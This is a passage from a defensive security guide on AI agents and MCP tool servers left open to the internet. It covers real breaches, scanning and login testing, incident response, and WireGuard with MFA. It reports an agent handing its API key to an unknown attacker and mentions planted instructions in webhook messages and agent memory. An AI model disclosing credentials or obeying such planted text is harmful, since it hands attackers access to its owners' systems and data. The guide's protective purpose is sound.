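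Hammouchi and Lenzini conclude that owners need to monitor the contents of replies. This could be fairly simple for the shop. Its list of tools should change only when somebody updates the software, so any other change should trigger an alert. A customer lookup normally returns one record, so repeated replies of 100 records should also trigger one. An attacker could disguise the stolen text but would find it harder to hide its size. The shop would have to run both checks on the tool server or on a proxy that decrypts the traffic, because encryption hides the contents from anything in between.

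### Confirmed break-ins

There appears to be no well-documented public case of a criminal copying a customer database or mailbox through a tool server that its owner had left open. Researchers found and reported the exposed records at Square Yards, at the private equity firm, and at the company behind CVE-2025-61510.

This is only weak evidence that such thefts are rare. The database would log a theft as ordinary requests, so a victim might never know. Companies may also keep quiet. Neither company that UpGuard contacted replied, and the private equity firm never disclosed the exposure.

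A confirmed theft of a different kind affected METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (METR, 2026). In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google login. A bug in the application silently turned the login off, leaving the agents open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of them for the key it used to pay for its AI model, and the agent handed it over.

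The attacker then added a way to log in to the server directly and used the stolen key for three weeks. The usage was worth about $600,000, although METR had received the credits for free. The key had no spending limit, and the extra usage didn't stand out because METR often runs large experiments. METR believes the attacker took no sensitive data.

In May, METR accidentally exposed a function for querying a database, and a bug in that function gave access to unpublished evaluation data. Attackers who were probing METR's systems at the time sent requests to the function, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. An independent researcher found it and reported it.

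An attacker also exploited a tool server that the German web host Mittwald had deliberately made public so that customers could manage their websites through AI assistants. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reports that the attacker used a flaw in the server to compromise 56 customer projects and went unnoticed for eight days. According to David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, the attacker read the session tokens of customers who used the server. A session token shows that a customer has already logged in, so a thief can usually use it to act as that customer without a password.

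At Chainstack, which runs blockchain infrastructure for other companies, an open tool server was one step in a longer attack. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* (2026) and *Chainstack zbulon sulm kibernetik me agjentë të inteligjencës artificiale*, an Albanian news report, describe the sequence:

1. On 26 October 2026, the attacker logged in to a test installation of Grafana, a monitoring dashboard, that still had its default administrator password.
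2. Grafana can pass requests on to internal services. The attacker used this to reach an MCP server that had no login and had administrator rights over the whole development system.
3. On 29 October, the attacker used stolen machine credentials to enter parts of the production system, which serves real customers.
4. On 31 October, the attacker copied secrets in bulk, used a stolen VPN key to reach the database network and queried the customer account database.

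Chainstack noticed the intrusion and cut off access the same day. The account database contained names, email addresses and password hashes. The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026) reports that the breach exposed this data, while Chainstack says only that it may have. The attacker queried the database, but it isn't clear how much they copied.

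The attacker reached Chainstack's MCP server through Grafana, so the server was probably not directly reachable from the internet. A tool server without a login is therefore a risk even on an internal network, because attackers may reach it through any other program they can break into.

Chainstack is highly confident that the attacker used ARTEX, a framework that coordinates AI agents. Mittwald also suspects that its attacker used AI, because some steps were only seconds apart, but an ordinary script could have been just as fast.

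AI agents can speed up an intrusion. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that in October 2026, agents run by the startup Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours, after human researchers had failed for several days. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. Agents also let one person attack many targets. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a single operator who used agents to automate more than 100 attacks and compromised 27 organizations.

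## Finding your own exposed agents and responding

Researchers who count exposed agents can only look from outside. An owner can also look from inside, which shows what program is behind an open port and why strangers can reach it. The work goes in this order:

1. List the addresses, hostnames and cloud accounts that the organization owns.
2. On each machine, check which programs are listening and what the firewall rules allow.
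3. Scan everything on the list from outside.
4. Confirm what each open port belongs to.
5. Test whether the service requires a login, without calling any function that changes data.
6. Make a named person responsible for each agent.

Owners should scan only their own systems and those they have written permission to test. Unauthorized access is a crime in many countries, and a missing login is not permission. GuidePoint Security's *When MCP Deployment Security Makes You Say AI, AI, AI* describes a search that found 2,045 open tool servers. The team didn't use any of them because doing so would have meant accessing data it had no authority to see.

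The list of addresses also has to be current on the day of the scan, because a cloud address the shop gave up last month may now belong to another customer. Some hosting companies have their own rules about testing, which the shop should read before scanning.

### Making the inventory

Bills are a good place to start because they show which cloud accounts exist. In each account, the provider's console lists the servers, public addresses and firewall rules, often separately for each region. The organization's domain records list its hostnames, and public certificate logs can include some that staff have forgotten.

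Padilla used eleven sources to find tool servers because no single source was adequate, and an owner will need several too. Platforms such as Vercel and Railway give each program a hostname under the platform's own domain, so a search for the shop's domain wouldn't find an agent there. Somebody has to check the shop's accounts on those platforms and any tunnel accounts.

An agent in an employee's private cloud account is harder to find. The shop can check for the signs mentioned earlier, such as database logins from unfamiliar addresses, and look for unexplained activity in the usage records of any AI model it pays for. These checks won't reveal an agent that works from a copy of the database, so it is also worth asking the staff, who will probably answer more honestly if they don't expect to be punished.

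The shop's finished inventory might begin like this:

| Program | Port | Who should reach it | Credentials it stores | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control panel | 18789 | Two members of staff | Its own login token | Operations manager |
| Tool server | 8000 | The agent program | Database password, mailbox credentials | Developer |
| Model server | 11434 | The agent program | None | Developer |

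The shop compares the third column with its scan results. The fourth column will save time after a break-in, when the shop has to replace every credential the agent held. If nobody will take responsibility for an agent, switching it off is usually the safest choice.

### Checking from inside and outside

On Linux, `ss -tlnp` lists the programs listening for TCP connections, with their addresses and ports. Any program that listens on 0.0.0.0 or a public address needs a reason to do so. The next step is to read the firewall rules on the server and in the provider's console.

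These checks can still miss an exposure, because a tunnel or reverse proxy can carry outside traffic to a program on the loopback address. The outside scan should therefore cover all 65,535 TCP ports on every IPv4 and IPv6 address. A scan of only the usual agent ports would miss a control panel that somebody had moved to another port.

The scan also has to come from a connection with no special access, such as a small rented server elsewhere. If the shop's firewall allows the office's address, a scan from the office will show port 18789 as open even though strangers can't reach it. If the office network blocks unusual outgoing ports, the scan will miss the port even when strangers can reach it.

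If the inside list shows a program listening on 0.0.0.0 but the outside scan finds its port closed, a firewall is probably its only protection. If a program listed as loopback-only is reachable from outside, the owner should look for a proxy, a tunnel or a forwarding rule.

To confirm that an open port belongs to a tool server, the owner can send the MCP handshake described earlier, or request the list of tools if the server supports only the July 2026 version of MCP. If neither works, the owner can try other common paths on the server, such as `/mcp`, as the security company Knostic does.

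Identical replies from many neighbouring addresses don't necessarily mean many agents. GuidePoint Security got more than 250 duplicate results from one block of 256 addresses, and removing such duplicates reduced its total from 2,305 servers to 2,045.

### Testing the login safely

The shop can test its own logins as follows:

1. Open the control panel in a private browser window. It should ask for a login before it shows any settings or conversations.
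2. Try the product's documented default passwords on the panel. They should all fail.
3. Ask the tool server for its list of tools without sending a credential. It should refuse.
4. Call the customer lookup function, again without a credential, for an invented customer added for this test. It should refuse this as well.
5. Ask the model server which models it has. Ollama has no login, so an answer from outside means that anyone can use it.

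Step 4 matters even if step 3 ends in a refusal, because a server can require a login to open a connection but still accept tool calls without one, as happened with the nginx-ui flaw described earlier. If the lookup returns the invented record, strangers can read real ones too. The shop shouldn't test the functions that change records or send email, because a successful test would have real effects.

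An outside researcher can't test a server as fully as its owner can. Knostic requested only tool lists, and all 119 servers it checked by hand returned one without a login. A list doesn't show whether a stranger could call the tools, but an owner can find out by running a single harmless lookup without logging in.

### What a scan can miss

A scan of IP addresses alone misses services that respond only to requests that include their hostname, which were 38.5% of the tool servers in the Censys data. So the owner's scanner has to send the hostname with each request.

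Certificate logs don't always include that hostname. If one certificate covers every name under a domain, the log shows only `*.shop.example`. The domain records and the proxy's configuration are better sources.

Equipment that a supplier installed may not be on any list. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) cites CISA's July warning about industrial controllers. Operators and suppliers sometimes connect these controllers through undocumented mobile modems, so routine scans leave them out. A contractor who sets up an agent on their own cloud account creates the same problem.

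A short-lived agent can also appear and disappear between scans. Xu and colleagues scanned the whole IPv4 internet for Ollama almost every day for a year and found 152,137 addresses. Half responded on five days or fewer, and 26.4% responded on only one day. Some of these servers may have moved to a new address, so the exposures could have lasted longer.

### How often to scan

Suppose the shop scans once a week and somebody opens port 8000 for three days. If the exposure starts at a random point in the week, the chance that a scan catches it is three in seven, or 43%. Otherwise, the port closes before the next scan and the shop never learns that it was open. In general, the chance of catching an exposure is its length divided by the time between scans, up to 100%.

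| Length of exposure | Chance that a weekly scan catches it | Chance that a daily scan catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 7% | 50% |
| 1 day | 14% | 100% |
| 3 days | 43% | 100% |
| 7 days | 100% | 100% |

A daily scan catches the three-day exposure after half a day on average, and after one day at most. If the port stays open indefinitely, a weekly scan takes three and a half days on average to find it. These figures assume that every scan works and covers the right addresses.

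Half a day may still be too slow, because a honeypot described earlier received its first probes within hours. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects data on internet attacks, recorded valid MCP handshakes from 49 addresses, so strangers are searching specifically for tool servers.

The shop can shorten the delay by scanning automatically after every deployment or firewall change, when a port is most likely to open. Scanning one server takes little time, so the daily scan can continue as a backup. A script on the server could also compare the listening programs with the inventory every few minutes. None of these checks would find an agent in a private account that the shop doesn't know about.

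### Scanners that look for flaws

Many products sold as MCP scanners check for flaws or malicious content in a tool server that the owner already knows about, and don't search for exposed servers.

| Type of check | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Port scan from outside | Which ports answer strangers | Services that need a hostname |
| Handshake and login test | Whether a running tool server accepts strangers | Servers that are not in the inventory |
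| Configuration review | Listening addresses, login settings and firewall rules | Bugs that make a program ignore its settings |
| Tool-description scan | The names and descriptions that a tool server provides | Flaws in the code behind them |
| Source-code scan | How the code handles inputs, and which outside components it uses | How the owner has set the program up |

In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable existing scanners are. They used a group of AI agents to build working servers from published source code and fix installation and startup errors. They then exchanged real MCP messages with each server to check that it worked. The collection contains 64,611 different servers, more than half of which can be tested while running.

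Existing scanners rated 96.89% of the servers as risky, so the rating gives an owner little help in deciding what to fix first. When Chen and colleagues checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. The scanners also gave inconsistent results.

The error rate applies to alerts, and one server can have several, so it doesn't mean that half of the flagged servers are safe. If a server had three alerts, each with an independent 50% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one was correct would be 87.5%. The servers also came from published code, so the study provides little evidence about how often owners leave real ones exposed.

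Scanners also miss many attacks. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP scanner on 1,907 agent sessions, some of which involved tampered tool servers. The scanner detected 15.9% of the attacks and raised a false alarm on 16.3% of the clean sessions, so an alert was almost useless as evidence of an attack. The test used only the scanner's fixed pattern rules. According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, the scanner can also analyse meaning, which may work better.

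An older test had a similar result. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. A scanner called mcp-scan detected four of them.

*VIPER-MCP* (2026) gives some reasons for these errors. One scanner often treated an ordinary ability, such as reading files, as evidence of a compromise. Many of the real flaws are in how the code handles the text it receives, which scanners that read only descriptions can't detect. The study's own tool analyses the code and then tries to confirm each flaw on a running server. It raised no false alarms on servers without known flaws, but it doesn't yet cover SQL injection, which would matter to a shop whose tool server queries a database.

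Running several scanners doesn't solve the problem by itself, because somebody still has to investigate each disagreement between them. *After the Party* (2026) found that three scanners for published OpenClaw add-ons disagreed on 38% of the 61,990 add-ons that all three had rated.

Simple facts are easier to check than hidden flaws. In *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), 39 of 42 alerts about components with no fixed version were correct. AppSec Santa's *MCP Server Security Audit 2026* (2026) says missing logins are also easier to check, since a scanner can read them directly from a configuration. The shop can act immediately on an open port or a missing login, and have a developer check any alert about a hidden flaw.

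### Free public scanning services

CISA's *Cyber Hygiene Services* offers free scanning to governments and critical infrastructure organizations in the United States, and organizations elsewhere can ask whether they qualify. A small online shop probably wouldn't qualify. CISA usually starts scanning within three business days after an organization completes enrolment. It sends weekly reports and immediate alerts about urgent findings.

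CISA's vulnerability scan covers only the public, static IPv4 addresses that an organization supplies, so it will miss any agent that isn't in the organization's own inventory. CISA scans again after 12 hours if the last scan found a critical vulnerability, but after seven days if it found nothing. A newly opened port on a previously clean server therefore has a 3 in 7 chance of being caught within three days.

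Shadowserver, a non-profit, scans the internet every day and sends organizations free reports about their own networks. Its *Network Reporting* page lists 145 types of report, including ones for exposed MySQL and PostgreSQL databases, mail services and Docker's control port. None of the descriptions mentions agents or MCP. If the shop's customer database became reachable from the internet, Shadowserver could report it. Shadowserver might also list the tool server as an ordinary web service, but the shop would have to work out that the service accepts tool calls from strangers.

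According to Shadowserver's *Get Reports*, an organization can request reports by network number, address block or domain, and can ask to receive only the changes. Receiving only the changes would make a new exposure easier to notice.

Shadowserver also supplies data to 201 national cybersecurity teams. In Shadowserver's *Who We Are*, Latvia's team calls Shadowserver its largest source of such data, and Germany's praises the daily reports on openly accessible services. National teams can pass these warnings on to the companies responsible for the IP addresses. For a small shop, that is often the hosting company, so the shop should make sure somebody reads email sent to the address on its hosting account.

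### Whether warnings shorten exposure

The best evidence comes from experiments in which only some owners received a warning. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) describes an email campaign about web servers that criminals were using to host misleading PDF files. Owners or hosts removed 29.6% of the files in the warned group and 6.1% in the control group.

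Hennig, Veit and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 581 compromised German websites, testing warnings from three senders and three ways of presenting the problem. Any warning significantly increased the number of repairs, and the sender and wording made little difference, but 58% of the warned websites remained unrepaired.

Repair rates after notification campaigns vary a great deal with the problem. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) reviewed several large campaigns. The repair rate was 57% after one about Heartbleed, a serious encryption software flaw disclosed in 2014, and at most 18% after one about exposed industrial systems and other misconfigured machines. Many owners would have repaired their servers without an email because Heartbleed was major news at the time.

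CISA says organizations typically reduce their risk and exposure by 40% in their first year of scanning. That figure is weaker evidence because it has no comparison group, and organizations that enrol are probably more willing to fix problems than those that don't.

There appears to be no controlled experiment on warning the owners of exposed agents, but warnings would probably help some of them. A single email would often come too late for servers that are online for only a day. However, 10.3% of the Ollama addresses that Xu and colleagues found, more than 15,000, answered on at least 90 different days, so their owners had plenty of time to act on a warning.

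Few owners seem to fix these servers unprompted. For five known Ollama flaws, only between 0.43% and 2.90% of the addresses on a vulnerable version later upgraded while Xu and colleagues were watching. (An owner who upgraded and changed address at the same time would not count.)

Reaching the owner is often the hardest part, because the public record for a rented address usually names the hosting company. Censys describes the same problem for industrial controllers, about 70% of which are on consumer and mobile networks. A researcher may be able to contact only the phone company, which has no control over the equipment.

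Xu and colleagues suggest that hosting companies warn their own customers. The five networks with the most exposed Ollama servers all belong to cloud or hosting companies, so a few companies could reach many owners. Hosting companies may not be eager to do this, as *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that many don't closely monitor abuse or make customers fix problems.

The shop can make itself easier to reach by publishing a security contact on its website. UpGuard had to use employees' personal addresses to reach the private equity firm.

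### Responding to an exposure

Suppose a scan finds the shop's tool server open on port 8000, and the cloud account's history shows that somebody added the firewall rule exposing it nine days ago. Closing the port stops new calls from strangers but doesn't undo anything an intruder did during those nine days. Stolen passwords and keys may still work from elsewhere, and any false records remain in the database.

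An intruder may also have created another way in. QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* describes malware that targets AI services and MCP servers. The malware adds its own login key, starts a program, and sets up a scheduled job to maintain the infection, so removing only one of these isn't enough. The shop's tool server has no function for running commands, so this is less likely there than on an exposed control panel, though an undiscovered flaw could still allow it.

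The response should go roughly in this order:

1. **Cut network access.** The shop blocks incoming and outgoing traffic at the provider's firewall, except from one address that an administrator uses, and turns off any tunnels. It leaves the server running, because shutting it down would erase evidence held in memory. At some providers a new rule doesn't end connections that are already open, so those need checking separately.
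2. **Preserve the logs.** An administrator makes a copy of the server's disk and saves the logs from the tool server, proxy, cloud firewall, database and mail provider in a separate account. Some services delete logs after a few days, and replacing a container can destroy the logs inside it.
3. **Replace every credential the agent held.** Here that means at least the database password and mailbox credentials. If the intruder could have read other files on the server, it also includes the control panel's token and any cloud or login keys.
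4. **Review database and mailbox activity.** The review should cover all nine days, plus the time since then if a stolen credential remained valid.
5. **Look for changes left behind.** These include new accounts, login keys, scheduled jobs, unfamiliar programs and altered instructions for the agent.
6. **Notify the people affected.** Customers, regulators and other companies may all need to know.
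7. **Scan again from outside.** The shop repeats the original test by address and by hostname.

The order can change in an emergency. If someone is using a stolen key, the shop should cancel the key before copying any logs.

Some services keep existing sessions and tokens active after a password change, so the shop also needs to cancel the old credentials, sign out every session, and then check that the old credentials fail. It should do this from a different computer and keep the new credentials off the old server, where an intruder might be able to read them.

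The logs may show whether anyone copied the customer records. At the usual 200 lookups a day, nine days should produce about 1,800 lookups. Copying the whole database at 100 customers per call would add only 500 more. The total of about 2,300 could look like a busy week, but the extra replies would be noticeably larger than normal. If the tool server kept no logs, the shop can't rule out a theft and should plan for that possibility.

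The shop can find altered records by comparing the database with a backup from before the exposure. Each difference should match a customer's request or a change staff made. The shop can also check the mailbox for messages nobody there sent, password resets nobody requested, new forwarding rules, and unfamiliar applications with access to it.

If there is any sign that an intruder could run commands, building a new server from a fresh installation is safer than cleaning the old one. The shop should check the agent's stored instructions and memory before moving them, since an attacker could have added text that the agent would follow later. It should also review the accounts on the new installation, because software can keep accounts that its owner thinks are gone, as Langflow did with its default account.

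The duty to notify depends on where the customers live. European Union data protection law requires a company to tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The shop may therefore have to report before it has finished investigating. If the risk to people is high, it must also tell them without undue delay. A useful message would warn customers about specific dangers, such as a convincing refund email that asks for a card number.

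One clean scan doesn't prove that the problem is fixed. Padilla points out that an endpoint that disappears after a warning can return at another address with the same flaw. At the shop, this could happen if the developer builds a new server with a script that still contains the old firewall rule. The shop should also correct the script and scan the new server as soon as it starts.

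## Moving an agent behind a VPN with multi-factor authentication

Closing the agent's ports keeps strangers out, but it also locks out staff who work from home. A virtual private network (VPN) lets them in through an encrypted tunnel that admits only chosen devices. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, so a stolen password isn't enough to log in. Many VPNs work without MFA, so the shop has to check that it has both.

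### How WireGuard builds a tunnel

WireGuard is a free VPN with code short enough for one person to read. Donenfeld (2017), in *WireGuard*, puts the Linux version at under 4,000 lines. Each device keeps its private key secret and shares the matching public key with the other devices.

Two devices can use these keys to agree on a secret without sending it. If the private keys are the numbers *a* and *b*, the public keys are *aG* and *bG*, where *G* is a fixed point on a mathematical curve. One device computes *a*(*bG*) and the other computes *b*(*aG*). Both get the same point, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper who knows both public keys has no practical way to work it out.

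Suppose the shop's operations manager connects to the server from a laptop at home.

1. The laptop creates a temporary key pair and sends the server one message. It contains the temporary public key, plus the laptop's permanent public key and a timestamp, both encrypted so that only the server can read them.
2. The server looks for the laptop's permanent key in its list. If the key is missing, or the timestamp is no later than the last one from that laptop, the server drops the message and sends nothing back.
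3. Otherwise, the server replies with a temporary public key of its own. Both sides combine the temporary and permanent keys to produce two session keys, one for each direction.
4. The laptop encrypts and numbers each packet. The server decrypts it, and accepts it only if it comes from a private address assigned to that laptop.

The timestamp stops an attacker from resending a recorded copy of the first message, and the packet numbers do the same for later traffic. According to WireGuard, the devices repeat the handshake every few minutes. They also erase old session keys, so a thief who later copies the laptop's private key can't decrypt traffic recorded earlier.

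A stranger who probes the server's WireGuard port gets no answer, just as if a firewall had dropped the packet. (There is one small exception. A server under heavy load may reply to a caller who already knows its public key.)

### Where MFA comes in

WireGuard checks only keys, so anyone who copies the key file from the manager's laptop can connect as that laptop. They can connect from any address, because WireGuard lets devices move between networks. The attacker who reached Chainstack's database network used a stolen VPN key.

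Donenfeld designed WireGuard to leave key distribution to other software, and MFA has to come from other software too. That software can check the user when a new device joins, each time the tunnel opens, or at a login page behind the tunnel. Checking only when a device joins is convenient, but a stolen device can keep its access for a long time. If approval lasts 90 days and someone steals the laptop on day 10, the thief could have 80 days of access unless the shop removes the device. A daily login would reduce that to a day at most.

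### What a phishing site can steal

Suppose the manager follows a link in an email to a copy of the shop's login page. The fake page immediately passes everything the manager types to the real one. What the attacker gets depends on the second factor.

| Second factor | How it works | What the phishing site gets |
|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | The service sends a short code to the user's phone | The code, while it is still valid |
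| Code from an app | The app and the service share a secret, from which both calculate a code that changes with the time | The current code, but not the secret |
| Push approval | The user's phone asks whether to allow the login | An approved login, if the user agrees |
| Hardware-bound passkey | The device signs a challenge with a private key that it can't export | No signature that the real site would accept |

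App codes usually change every 30 seconds, which is enough time for a program to relay one to the real site. Whether the user enters a code or approves a push, the attacker also receives the session token that the real site issues after login, so the attacker stays logged in after the code expires. Some push systems make the user type a number shown on the login page. This prevents absent-minded approvals, but a fake page can show the same number.

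A passkey protects against fake login pages because the browser ties it to the site's real address. If the shop's passkey belongs to `login.shop.example`, the browser won't use it on `login-shop.example`, even if the manager is fooled. Some passkeys sync between devices through a cloud account, so an attacker who takes over that account may get the passkey. A hardware-bound passkey avoids this risk because it isn't copied to the cloud.

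Passkeys don't protect a session after login, since malware on the laptop can copy the session token. They also help much less if the login page offers a text message as an alternative, because a phisher can choose that option. An intruder might also add a second factor of their own. In Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike describes a group that broke into Microsoft 365 accounts with stolen session tokens and sometimes registered a new MFA device. The shop should require an existing passkey before anyone can add another, and send an alert when someone does.

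### Moving the shop's control panel

At the start, the shop's control panel listens on 0.0.0.0, port 18789, and the cloud firewall allows traffic to that port from anywhere. Two members of staff need the panel. The shop makes the change in this order:

1. It installs WireGuard on the server and on both laptops. Each device creates its own key pair, and only the public keys leave it.
2. It gives the server the private address 10.8.0.1 and lists the two laptops in the server's configuration, shown below.
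3. It opens UDP port 51820 in the cloud firewall for WireGuard, and checks that both laptops can reach 10.8.0.1.
4. It changes the panel's listening address to 10.8.0.1 and restarts the panel. The tool server and model server stay on 127.0.0.1.
5. It deletes the cloud firewall rule for port 18789.

```
[Interface]
Address = 10.8.0.1/24
ListenPort = 51820
PrivateKey = <server's private key>

[Peer]                       # operations manager's laptop
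PublicKey = <laptop's public key>
AllowedIPs = 10.8.0.2/32

[Peer]                       # support lead's laptop
PublicKey = <laptop's public key>
AllowedIPs = 10.8.0.3/32
```

Step 3 comes before step 5 so that a mistake in the WireGuard settings doesn't lock everyone out. If a laptop goes missing, the shop deletes the laptop's entry and reloads the configuration.

Someone with a copied key file and the panel's token could still get in, so the shop adds MFA by installing a login proxy. This reverse proxy sends each visitor to the shop's identity provider (the service that handles staff logins) and requires a passkey. The proxy takes over the address 10.8.0.1, and the panel moves to 127.0.0.1. If the panel stayed on 10.8.0.1, staff or an intruder could skip the login by going straight to port 18789. The panel should keep its own token because requests from the proxy will look local.

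The shop then tests the result.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A rented server elsewhere tries port 18789 on the public address | No connection |
| A staff laptop tries the private address with the VPN off | No connection |
| The same laptop tries again with the VPN on | A login page that asks for a passkey |
| The laptop tries ports 18789 and 8000 on 10.8.0.1 | No connection |
| A laptop that the shop has removed from the list tries the VPN | No connection |

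The shop should repeat the first test over IPv6 if the server has an IPv6 address.

A common problem after a restart is that the login proxy launches before WireGuard has created the address 10.8.0.1, so the proxy may fail to start. The right fix is to make the proxy start after WireGuard. Somebody in a hurry might instead change the address to 0.0.0.0, but the closed cloud firewall would prevent that from exposing the login page.

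### SSH tunnel, self-run VPN or managed network

An SSH tunnel is the simplest option for one technical owner. SSH is the usual way to log in to a Linux server, and it can also carry other connections. This command makes the panel available on the owner's own laptop at port 18789, while the panel stays on the server's loopback address:

```
ssh -N -L 18789:127.0.0.1:18789 owner@server.shop.example
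```

A managed private network such as Tailscale builds WireGuard tunnels, but the vendor keeps the list of devices and distributes their public keys. Staff join by logging in through an identity provider, which can require MFA.

| | SSH tunnel | Self-run WireGuard | Managed private network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What strangers can find | An SSH login | Normally nothing | Usually nothing |
| What each user needs | An account on the server | A key pair and an entry in the list | An account with the identity provider |
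| Where MFA comes from | The SSH server, if the owner sets it up | A separate login page | The identity provider |
| Main drawback | The account can often run commands on the server too | Somebody has to add and remove keys by hand | An intruder at the company, or in the owner's account there, might be able to add a device |

For the shop, a managed network is probably the best choice. The staff need the panel but don't need to run commands on the server, so SSH accounts would give them too much access. When an employee leaves, the owner can close one account instead of tracking down keys. An owner who doesn't want to trust another company can run WireGuard with a login proxy, as in the example, though this takes more work.

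### Webhooks and other callers from outside

Some callers, including outside services that send webhooks, can't join the shop's VPN. A webhook is a request that an outside service sends to a customer's server after an event such as a payment or a new chat message.

The shop can often avoid webhooks by having its own software check for new messages. Its tool server already fetches email from the provider over an outgoing connection, so the support mailbox needs no open port. Checking once a minute delays each message by 30 seconds on average, which hardly matters for customer support.

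If a service only offers webhooks, the shop needs a public address for them, but it doesn't have to make the agent public. It can run a small separate program that accepts webhooks and does nothing else. In the proxy nginx, the rules might look like this:

```
location = /webhooks/chat { proxy_pass http://127.0.0.1:9000; }
location /                { return 404; }
```

A request for any other path, including the control panel, gets an error. The receiving program then checks who sent the webhook. Many services sign their requests with a secret that they share with the customer:

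signature = HMAC(secret, time + message)

HMAC is a function whose output can't be predicted without the secret. The program calculates the signature itself and rejects any request whose signature doesn't match. It should also reject requests that are more than a few minutes old or that repeat a recent message number, so that an attacker can't resend a captured request. If the service publishes the addresses it uses, the firewall can block all others.

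The shop should test this by sending an unsigned request from outside, through the proxy. A test that bypassed the proxy would have missed the BlueBubbles flaw described earlier. A valid signature proves only which service delivered a message, and the customer who wrote it may still have included instructions meant to mislead the agent.

### Machines that can't answer an MFA prompt

An unattended backup job can't tap a phone or touch a security key. Giving the job an ordinary account, excluding that account from MFA and saving the password in a script is easy, but it lets an attacker log in with the password alone. Arctic Wolf's *September 2025 Update on Aggressive Ongoing Akira Ransomware Campaign* (2025) reported VPN logins to accounts that existed only to synchronize staff directories and were never meant to use the VPN.

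It is safer to give each machine its own key pair and a private address that can reach only one port. The shop's backup server, for example, could have the address 10.8.0.4. An administrator passes MFA when adding the key, and the machine then uses the key without an MFA prompt.

An intruder on a machine can copy its key, even though nobody can phish it. Storing the key in a security chip prevents copying, where the software supports the chip. Using a credential that expires after an hour also limits the damage from a stolen copy. Because a backup server normally connects from one fixed address, the shop can set an alert for connections from any other address.

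### How much protection MFA gives

Microsoft measured the effect of MFA among its own business customers in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023). The study covered accounts with suspicious activity between 22 April and 22 September 2022. Specialists reviewed the logs of a sample and confirmed 1,525 break-ins on accounts with MFA and 15,195 on accounts without it.

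No team could review every account, so the researchers used a method epidemiologists use for under-reported events. They estimated what share of all break-ins the review had caught, then divided the number of confirmed break-ins by that share.

| | With MFA | Without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed break-ins | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated share caught by the review | 2.20% to 3.01% | 0.18% to 0.26% |
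| Estimated break-ins in total | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Share of accounts broken into | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

The reduction in risk is 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.22%. The study also reports that more than 99.99% of accounts with MFA stayed secure, but so did about 99% of accounts without it.

The 99.22% reduction is much less precise than its two decimal places suggest, because it depends heavily on the estimated share of break-ins that the review caught among accounts with and without MFA. The totals and percentages imply about 750 million accounts with MFA and 700 million without. If the review had caught the same share of break-ins in both groups, the reduction would have been about 91%. The true shares may well differ as much as the study estimates, since MFA could make an intrusion more noticeable.

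The study was also observational, and organizations that turn on MFA probably take other precautions, which would make MFA look more effective than it is. Microsoft sells login services, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

A separate part of the study partly avoids these problems. Meyer and colleagues examined 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked, and found 7,861 that had MFA and that an attacker had tried to enter with the leaked password. MFA stopped 98.56% of those attacks, so attackers got into roughly 113 accounts. Without MFA, most of the attacks would presumably have succeeded, since the attackers already had the right password.

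| Second factor | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Code from Microsoft's app | 0.99% |
| Push approval in Microsoft's app | 0.97% |
| Code by text message | 1.66% |

The difference between app codes and push approvals is too small to be meaningful. Text messages stopped 98.3% of attacks and the app stopped about 99%. The study describes text messages as 40.8% less effective than the app because it compares their failure rates. It did not test passkeys or hardware keys.

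How well MFA works probably depends more on the type of attack than on the choice between an app and a text message. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts by Doerfler and colleagues, in which login challenges and MFA stopped 100% of automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. MFA should therefore stop nearly all attempts to reuse leaked passwords against the shop, but the figures are much weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who has chosen the shop and built a phishing page for its staff. Protection against that kind of attacker is the main reason passkeys are worth the extra effort.

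### SonicWall accounts with one-time codes

From late July 2025, attackers using Akira ransomware logged in to the VPN service on SonicWall firewalls, even with accounts that required a one-time code. According to Security Affairs' *Akira Ransomware bypasses MFA on SonicWall VPNs*, more than half of the intrusions Arctic Wolf studied involved such accounts.

Arctic Wolf could not explain how the attackers got past the codes. It thinks they probably stole the passwords earlier through a flaw from 2024, which would explain how they logged in to fully updated devices. They may also have stolen the secrets behind the codes. A firewall that checks one-time codes has to store the same secret as the user's app, so a thief who copies it can calculate every future code. A service that uses passkeys stores only public keys, which a thief can't use to log in.

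Judging how well the codes work from the "more than half" figure requires knowing what share of SonicWall's VPN accounts used them, which nobody has published. If 90% of accounts used codes but only 55% of the intrusions involved those accounts, the codes would still have provided a lot of protection.

Updating a firewall doesn't invalidate stolen passwords or the secrets used to generate one-time codes, so Arctic Wolf recommends resetting both on any firewall that ever ran a vulnerable version. It also suggests blocking VPN logins from hosting companies' networks, because most of these attackers connected from them, while staff usually connect from broadband.

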